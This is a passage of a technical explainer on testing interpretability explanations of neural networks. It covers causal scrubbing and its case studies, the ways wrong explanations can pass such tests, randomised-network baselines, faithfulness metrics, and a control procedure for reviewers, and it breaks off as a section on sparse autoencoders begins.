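The correct answer is True for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both first numbers exceed 3, so swapping A's activations between the two inputs shouldn't hurt the model's performance. D's activations are also interchangeable, because each input has at least one relevant number above 3. B's are not, because the second number is above 3 in only one of the inputs. C's activation can come from any input.

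### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes many permitted swaps in the same run. It begins at the output and works back towards the input:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label, True.
2. The output depends on D, so draw an input that agrees with the reference on D's feature, say (8, 0, 4).
3. D depends on A, B and C. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, say (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number exceeds 3, say (2, 1, 6). For C, draw any input.
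4. A supposedly needs only the first number, so keep the 9 and take A's other two numbers from another random input. Treat B the same way, keeping the 1.
5. Compute A, B and C from these numbers, pass the results to D, and compare the model's answer with the label True.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

B now processes a 1, although the reference input had a 6 in that position. The hypothesis allows this because the 9 alone makes the OR true. By the end, the model has processed pieces of five inputs, and only the label comes from the reference input, (5, 6, 7).

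The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* converts the average loss to a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's answers among the inputs, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the swaps, and L_model is the loss of the untouched model. The result can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it isn't a true fraction.

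Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged, whereas the interchange interventions described earlier include swaps that should change the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind interchange interventions.

### Parentheses: 88%, 84% and 72%

Redwood's researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" isn't, because its second closing parenthesis has no matching opening parenthesis before it.

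The team believed, based on earlier work, that the model makes two checks. Attention heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses. Head 2.1 indicates whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. The team then added claims about where the information in these heads comes from.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
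| The three heads report these checks to the output | 93% |
| Also: heads 1.0 and 2.0 read only the first parenthesis's position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of open parentheses | 88% |
| Instead: head 2.1 reads every position separately and looks for negative depth there | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

Each claim added to the hypothesis allows more swaps. The basic claim alone allows head 2.1 to receive any single string that gives the same result on the depth check, while the more detailed claim allows each position it reads to come from a different string. A test of the full hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of which feed head 2.1.

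Small errors add up quickly under these conditions, because one sign of negative depth is enough for head 2.1 to reject a string. If each of the 42 inputs had a 1% chance of producing a false alarm, about 34% of balanced strings would trigger at least one. So a more specific hypothesis can score lower without being a worse explanation. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters explains nothing, yet it always recovers 100% because it permits no harmful swaps.

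The lower score can also help researchers find a mistake. An early version of the detailed claim about head 2.1 recovered only 77%, mostly because the scrubbed model kept rejecting balanced strings. The team had assumed that an earlier head attended only to the current and later positions, but it also gave some attention to earlier positions. Correcting the formula for this raised the score to 84%.

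The 72% score is nevertheless less impressive than it sounds. On this scale, the shuffled baseline's loss of 4.30 counts as 0% and the untouched model's loss of 0.0003 counts as 100%. The fully scrubbed model has a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the test strings are balanced, a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%.

This comparison somewhat understates the quality of the hypothesis, because the scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each of its mistakes adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", which shows that the explanation captured something. But that advantage is much smaller than "72% recovered" suggests.

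### Induction heads: from 35% to 86%

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a language model with two attention layers. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared before and the text now ends in "Durs", they raise the probability of "ley".

In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token (a short piece of text) came before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds a position whose previous token matches the current token, and copies the token there. It finds the match by comparing its query with the key at each position, and the values are the information it copies. The simple hypothesis was that queries and values come directly from the tokens, and keys only from the head that records previous tokens.

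The researchers scrubbed these three inputs separately and then together, revising the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
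| Treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the other three scores. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured score was 35%. Three claims that look tolerable separately can therefore form a poor explanation when combined, which is a good reason to test them together.

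The team preferred the hypothesis that scored 86% to the one that scored 91%. The 91% hypothesis scores higher because it leaves four heads unscrubbed and so is less specific about what they do. The 86% hypothesis includes a simple description of what three of those heads do.

The percentages here have a different zero point from those in the parentheses study. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads processed an unrelated text while the rest of the model ran normally. Each percentage is a share of this 0.053 gap. The induction heads' score of 86% therefore doesn't show that they are better understood than the parentheses model, which scored 72%.

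### The indirect-object circuit again

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The circuit had kept 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. Under causal scrubbing, it kept 50% when he left all the MLP layers along its paths intact, as in the original study, and 22% when he restricted which MLP layers and earlier paths could supply input to each head.

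He says the score is lower because resampling does more damage than averaging on this task, and because causal scrubbing tests paths rather than whole heads.

The results also varied a lot between prompts. In the 50% test, the standard deviation was 57 percentage points over 100 prompts, so the average is uncertain by about six points. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought, but he didn't consider the score low enough to cast strong doubt on the circuit. He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour.

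### Errors that cancel out

A false hypothesis can get a perfect score if its swaps improve the model's performance on some inputs and hurt it equally on others. Suppose the task is XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but the model always returns the first bit. Someone proposes that it returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit.

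| Input | Correct answer | Model's answer | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average loss is unchanged, which counts as 100% recovery even though the hypothesis is about the wrong bit. One could object that this model does no better than random guessing, so the percentage formula gives 0 divided by 0.

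A model can do much better than chance and still have the same problem. Suppose each input is a list of three digits from 0 to 9 followed by either 1 or −1. The task is to add the four numbers, but the model's answer is always 2 too high. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model ignores the final number. In a quarter of cases, scrubbing replaces a 1 with a −1, which makes the model's answer correct. In another quarter, it replaces a −1 with a 1, which increases the error to 4. In the other half, the error remains 2. The average error is therefore still 2, well below the 6 that random labels give, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. With squared error, the average would rise from 4 to 6, which would reveal the problem.

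Redwood's three-number example has the same weakness. Suppose the correct answer is True when either of the first two numbers exceeds 3, but D computes A AND B instead of A OR B. Under the OR hypothesis, the algorithm can exchange D's activations only among inputs with the same correct answer. This moves the model's mistakes from one input to another without changing their number. The model was right on (5, 6, 7) and wrong on (8, 0, 4), but after the exchanges it is sometimes wrong on the first and sometimes right on the second.

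The simplest remedy is to compare the losses before and after scrubbing for each input, then average the absolute differences. In the XOR case, the loss changes by 0.5 on every input. In the addition case, the average error falls from 2 to 1 on lists that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1. The risk of cancellation is greatest for a model that makes many mistakes, because a scrubbed model can improve only where the original was imperfect.

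### The same answers by other steps

A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing if it predicts the right answers but describes the wrong steps. Suppose a model receives two positive numbers and computes whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. The hypothesis that it computes whether x₀ is greater than x₁ recovers 100%, because the two comparisons always give the same result for positive numbers. The results can differ if one number is negative. With x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, x₀ is greater, but 1/2 isn't less than −1.

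The usual advice is to make the hypothesis more specific. That works for sorting, because an interpretation graph that specifies the intermediate lists of quicksort would fail on a model that uses mergesort. But in the reciprocal case, specifying that one node stores x₀ and another stores x₁ isn't enough. Any two inputs with the same x₀ also have the same 1/x₀, so every permitted swap still leaves the output unchanged.

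Researchers can test the stored value itself with a rewrite from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. They write the activation as a predicted value plus an error, claim that only the prediction matters, and replace the error with one from another input. Suppose x₀ is 2 and x₁ is 4. The model stores 0.5 and 0.25, so it correctly outputs that x₀ is not greater. Under the false claim, 0.5 is split into a prediction of 2 and an error of −1.5. If the replacement errors come from inputs where x₀ is 8 and x₁ is 5, the stored values become −5.875 and −0.8. The first value is now smaller than the second, so the model's output flips.

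### Features that go together, and parts that get in the way

If two features always occur together in the test data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them, because they permit the same swaps. Even if they are only strongly correlated, the test can miss most of a mistake. The parentheses team first claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers of open and closed parentheses, and this explanation recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but the team couldn't have told from the 88% alone that something was missing.

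Researchers can separate such features only by using inputs on which they differ, and these may be hard to find. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with particular names at several exact positions. If only one text in the dataset has those names in those positions, the algorithm has no other text to swap in. Researchers would then have to write or generate suitable texts.

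A different error comes from leaving out parts that lower the model's performance. Suppose a model's useful heads add 5 to the logit difference and its inhibitory heads subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. An explanation accounts for only 3.5 of the 5 and ignores the inhibitory heads. Scrubbing replaces those heads' activations with ones from random inputs, which removes most of their effect. The scrubbed model also reaches 3.5, so the explanation appears complete. The indirect-object circuit contains two inhibitory heads.

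Random errors can disappear in much the same way. If two parts of a model carry the same error, the errors reinforce each other. Swapping the parts independently makes the errors partly cancel, so the scrubbed model does better than it should. That gain can offset the loss from leaving a useful mechanism out of the hypothesis.

The most extreme example in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* is a guessing game. A model has to guess a hidden bit that it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns nothing, so it averages 0.25 points.

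Suppose someone claims that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. To find permitted swaps, the algorithm now looks up the right answer itself. Half the time, it replaces a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in hard rounds and about 2.6 overall, more than ten times the original score. A score so far above the model's own signals a problem, but a smaller gain of this kind could hide an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis.

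### Letting an opponent refine the hypothesis

Redwood Research proposed an adversarial test for these problems. An opponent can add details to the hypothesis, and each detail rules out some swaps. If the added details change the average loss considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In the inhibitory-head example, the opponent adds the missing heads, which lower the logit difference by 1.5, from 3.5 to 2, or 57% of the model's value. In the XOR case, the opponent can forbid swaps between 01 and 11, the swaps that improved the model's answers. The error on each of those inputs then returns to 1, and the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

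Combining two hypotheses is easy if they use the same graph, since the combined hypothesis allows only the swaps that both allow. But researchers can draw a model's graph in many ways, and an opponent may need one that is incompatible with the original. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* reports that nobody had found a way to combine hypotheses with incompatible graphs. It also suggests that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. The adversarial test therefore depends on the opponent's ability to think of what the explanation is missing.

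### Average loss or individual outputs?

One could avoid much of this by comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's on the same inputs. A commenter on the appendix argued for this comparison with an example. A network has learned sin(x), but the researcher tests it on data where the correct value is always 0. If scrubbing turned its output into cos(x), the average squared error over a full cycle would be the same, so the hypothesis would recover 100% of the performance while describing a different function. Even comparing the loss on each input would miss the change if scrubbing produced −sin(x), which is as far from 0 as sin(x) at every point.

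Redwood's researchers preferred average loss because some of a model's behaviour is noise. A network with random weights produces definite outputs, and matching them all would require explaining every accidental detail of those weights. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues add in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that matching every output still wouldn't prove that the claims about the model's internals were correct. Replying to the commenter, one of them gave the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that finds only one of the three parts reproduces every output but misses the other two.

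The disagreement is about how to treat a discrepancy that averages to zero. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model does well on one dataset, in order to judge whether it will do well on another. If the discrepancy comes from random interference between features, explaining it won't help, and a measure based on outputs would penalise a good explanation for omitting it. But the discrepancy could also come from a rule that the model applies to a few inputs, with gains and losses that happen to balance in this dataset. The same rule might determine the model's behaviour on another dataset. A memorised shortcut could also do little harm on the test data and a lot elsewhere.

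Average loss is a reasonable measure for the narrow claim that an explanation accounts for a model's average performance on the data tested. Someone who wants to use the explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs needs to show that the remaining discrepancies are noise, for example by checking whether any feature of the input predicts them. The indirect-object circuit would fail this check, since its scores were systematically lower when a sentence named Mary before John.

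### Use since 2025

Researchers still cite causal scrubbing, but its influence is easier to find in other tests than in full runs of the algorithm. Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the procedure for networks used in biostatistics and treats a large rise in loss as a sign that the hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect.

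*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the underlying principle to a case where the right answer is known. A random process with hidden states generates the training data, so the researchers know which states a transformer would need to track. They can check whether interventions on a proposed internal state have the predicted effect, and compare the results with those from an untrained transformer.

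The full algorithm is hard to run partly because it follows every path from output to input, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. The algorithm also swaps a node's activations between two inputs only when their values for that node match exactly, even if the node stores a continuous quantity such as a proportion. Redwood Research acknowledged that it was inconsistent to require perfect matches while accepting imperfect scores.

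### Shlegeris's verdict and the replies

Within months, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that he had made a substantial mistake in thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. A score of 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. But he couldn't tell whether an explanation with a score such as 20% or 50% was good enough for practical purposes or nearly useless.

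In a later review, he still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, "by a pretty large margin". But he wrote that its main contribution was to show how far published explanations were from matching the models. The results helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability research, and he wished that the organisation had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation for a model beyond toy size, and suggested judging interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks instead.

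Shlegeris thought that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad, which he believed they were. An early commenter had worried that the method set the bar too high for a circuit to count as real. The parentheses study gives some support to both views. The low scores exposed real errors, but they were also partly due to combining dozens of inputs in a model where one false alarm could cause a wrong answer.

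Lawrence Chan, another co-author, agreed with much of the review but thought it understated the method's use. Researchers had applied it to many toy and very small models with decent success. His own tests had largely confirmed an existing explanation of modular addition, and two other researchers had used similar tests to check their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These examples show that an explanation can pass, though all involve small models, which Shlegeris had excluded from his claim.

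Thomas Kwa asked whether the pessimism extended to circuits without labels, meaning small sets of parts that perform a task well even if nobody can say what each part does. Another participant replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people could fully understand. For unlabelled circuits, the participant said, the answer would depend on the model's design and on how small the circuits had to be. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* has since tested one design, and even its small circuits didn't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. The researchers used mean ablation instead and left full scrubbing as a goal.

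## Checking whether a wrong explanation would pass the same test

Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to an explanation that names the wrong input bit, because errors can cancel out. The score alone doesn't reveal this problem, which someone found by testing a deliberately false explanation. A reviewer can check any fidelity test in a similar way by trying it on rival explanations of the same network, networks that have learned nothing, and cases where the right answer is already known.

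### Rival explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors searched for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

The team first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

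They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then requires either to be true. The team looked for groups of neurons that could hold these intermediate values and tested them by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 placements of the values that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, even though the algorithms describe different steps. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" is true, while both of the other algorithm's intermediate values are false.

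No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and the number of rival explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations counted as rivals even if they described the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has just four input pairs, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer rival explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, which had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

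Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but there is evidence that language models also contain alternative circuits for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour to within a small error, because a large model has so many subsets of connections that some of them produce nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

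Bayat Makou and colleagues found rival circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The rival circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so choosing among them would change what a reviewer concludes about the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy.

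Méloux and his co-authors say that researchers who stop requiring a single explanation could accept any that predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it, as long as they state which of these they want. Researchers who insist on a single explanation need stricter tests. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. A stricter test could require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify everything it leaves out. Researchers could also require the explanation to pass several kinds of test.

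### Matching an algorithm to a network

The 159 placements passed a test based on causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain the theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

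In a small network built by hand for this task, two hidden units represent each pair, and both are 0 only if the pair matches. If the first input is (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". On another input, the first pair is (1, 0), which doesn't match. An interchange intervention copies that pair's result into the first run. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer becomes "yes". In the network, the two units for the first pair change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the output should also change to "yes".

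The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this works for every permitted intervention i:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

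When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the pairs task, rather than building one by hand, they couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along different axes. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map from activations to variables until swapping activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts. This makes it easier to find a real match, but it also trains the map to pass the test.

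### Why an unrestricted map proves so little

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma", by Sutter and colleagues, proves that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to a network, but only if the network solves the task and four further assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

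The map translates activations into variables and back again. In an ordinary run, the two translations cancel out, so the activations don't change. But a swap can create a combination of variable values that no single input produces. Nothing in the network determines which activation this combination should translate back to, so the map can translate it to one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, in which case the map is in effect carrying out the algorithm instead of the network.

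In their experiments, linear maps matched the pairs algorithm much less well in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network handled each step. That difference nearly disappeared with non-linear maps, which matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. Non-linear maps even matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

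One reply is that these maps fail on cases unlike those they were trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. An ordinary test on new sentences had not revealed this, because those sentences used the same names as the training sentences. A reviewer should therefore ask for test cases that differ from the training cases in some respect that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

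Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network implements the algorithm, because anyone with the map can use it to control the network, but they expect a good explanation to also generalise. If a child solves the task by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same, that method should still work when arrows replace the faces in one of the pairs. They cite an experiment in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on altered tasks, such as a price comparison with the price given in Turkish lira.

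Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong explanations can pass even then. One of its examples is the absurd claim that a model writes "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. Suppose the model chooses the verb using a number n, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Another number, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb.

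"The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for both. A linear map can rewrite each activation as two variables, g and n − g. For "the man", these are −1 and 0. If we change g to the woman's value, 1, and leave n − g at 0, n becomes 1 and the model writes "are", as the false explanation predicts. The model never used gender to choose the verb. It wrote "are" because changing g with n − g fixed also changes n.

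A more plausible explanation failed in a similar way. Researchers had proposed that when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers, it stores whether to carry a 1. Adding 18 + 11 requires no carry, so copying its stored carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't reliably produce this change, but slightly more flexible linear maps could.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions where the map had supposedly found the carry. The model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this doesn't completely rule out a carry stored there. But the same kind of map could also use the supposed carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry, so a wrong explanation did pass the same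 test.

Limiting the map further doesn't guarantee that a wrong explanation will fail the test, since a similar result has been proved for rotations under stricter conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

### Networks with nothing to explain

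In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance results.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, because random weights scramble the information about which words are in a sentence without destroying it, and a probe can learn to use what remains.

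Chance is therefore too low a baseline for a claim about what a network has learned. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, T.
2. Randomise the weights and repeat the whole method, including any search or training.
3. Do this for B random networks and count how many score at least T.
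4. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least } T}{B + 1}$$

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well.

The researchers compared probes on trained models with probes on 20 random networks per task. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did so only in the middle layers. In another language model, the researchers probed for the locations of named places. They used a stricter baseline that randomised the layers but kept the learned representations of words, and probes on the trained model's final layers still clearly beat it.

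The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random network that matches the trained one raises the p-value to 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold. More random networks would give a finer test. The result would be much clearer for the maps in "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma", where p would be 1 if all 20 untrained models matched the algorithm as well as the trained one.

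The same formula works for circuits, but what it tests depends on the comparison. Repeating the search in randomised networks shows whether the method finds high-scoring circuits even in networks that have learned nothing. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size in the trained network shows whether the choice of parts matters. If 3 of 99 random circuits score at least as high as the original circuit, p is 4/100, or 0.04.

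Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network "a very low bar", and it can't show that an explanation describes the right algorithm. They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions it should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation e then has the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

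where q is a question, such as what happens if someone changes an activation, and D measures the error.

For example, "it adds the angles" and "it adds the numbers" tie on sums of numbers from 0 to 5, but turning an angle inside the dial network distinguishes them. If several explanations remain tied, researchers should report that uncertainty, much as a clinical trial reports a range for a drug's effect. Under the proposal, researchers still choose which questions to ask, but they must state their choice, so a reviewer can object to it.

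### Cases with a known answer

A good test should also recognise a correct explanation. To check this, researchers need a model whose reasons they know. They can use models compiled from programs to check tests of circuit explanations. For explanations in words, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such models by editing the facts that language models use, mostly by adding new facts to the prompt.

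For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then mechanistically faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Zaman and Srivastava define a metric's causal diagnosticity as how often it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score:

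$$\text{diagnosticity} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A metric that assigned scores at random, without ties, would get 0.5. The study tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. Some metrics apply to explanations given after an answer, others to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. CC-SHAP applies to both.

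| Metric | What it checks | Range over eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.345–0.898 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps someone or something predict the answer | 0.005–0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | As above, for reasoning before the answer | 0.318–0.939 |
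| Early answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.286–0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots affects the answer | 0.266–0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether errors in the reasoning affect the answer | 0.405–0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives rewording of the reasoning | 0.509–0.609 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, but it scored significantly above 0.5 in only five of the eight tests. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-step reasoning. A metric's success on one model was also a poor predictor of its success on another. For example, on the fact-checking task, the filler-token metric scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma.

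Simulatability and counterfactual edits give only a few possible scores, so the two explanations often tie, and the diagnosticity formula counts every tie as a failure. A diagnosticity near zero therefore doesn't mean that a metric usually scores the unfaithful explanation higher. When Zaman and Srivastava compared a yes-or-no version of the filler-token metric with a continuous one, diagnosticity on Qwen's fact-checking task rose from 0.008 to 0.824. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties, and reporting wins, ties and losses separately would show how much.

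The labels for which explanation is faithful can also be wrong, because an edit may not have worked. If it did, the faithful explanation should be more likely than the unfaithful one under the edited model. This held nearly always for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies, which required the models to disregard well-known capital cities. The two highest scores in the table, 0.939 and 0.898, both come from the analogy task, so they are weak evidence that CC-SHAP works.

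### A control procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can combine these controls as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the inputs, the kinds of explanation allowed and the score before running any controls.
2. Write at least one plausible but wrong explanation and test it in the same way. If the method trains a map or searches for a circuit, the rival should get the same training data and number of attempts. An absurd rival is useful as well, such as a carry that changes a sum by 7.
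3. Repeat the whole method on randomised networks, and compare any circuit with random circuits of the same size. Use at least 99 of each if the cost allows, so that the p-value can be as low as 0.01.
4. Try the test on a model with a known mechanism, after checking that any edits worked. Count how often the right explanation wins, ties and loses.
5. If a rival survives, look for a condition under which it makes a different prediction, and test that condition. If nobody can find one, report both explanations.

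Evaluations should report the gap between the explanation's score and that of its best competitor. A score of 95% is unimpressive if a wrong explanation gets 94%, while 60% may be informative if every wrong explanation scores below 10%.

### What uniqueness would add

If only one explanation on the list passed the tests, a reviewer wouldn't have to worry that another one fits equally well but predicts something different. A second analyst who used the same list and tests should also reach the same conclusion. This agreement matters when a developer submits an explanation as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that evidence from circuits doesn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis.

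But whether an explanation is unique depends on which explanations and tests someone considered. Suppose a reviewer tests the dial network only on numbers from 0 to 5 and considers only "it adds the numbers" and "it multiplies the numbers". Only the first passes, but it still predicts the wrong output for 9 and 5. A unique explanation also isn't necessarily understandable. The full record of a network's activations on an input is unique, but it isn't a good explanation.

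People can also understand a system without having a unique explanation of it. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network agree for every condition a reviewer cares about, they are equally safe to use for those conditions. If they disagree for one condition, the reviewer can't rely on either explanation for it until someone tests the network under that condition.

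## Judging simplified copies of a model and descriptions of it in words

Circuits and algorithms describe a network in terms of its own parts. Researchers also train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first, and then study the imitation. This adds the risk that the replacement model produces the right outputs through steps the original never takes.

Replacement models became popular because individual neurons, the units in a layer that each output one number, seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the combinations before they can interpret them.

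### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes in an activation a, which is a list of numbers, and tries to output the same list. In between, it has to describe the list as a sum of stored directions, or features, each multiplied by a strength:

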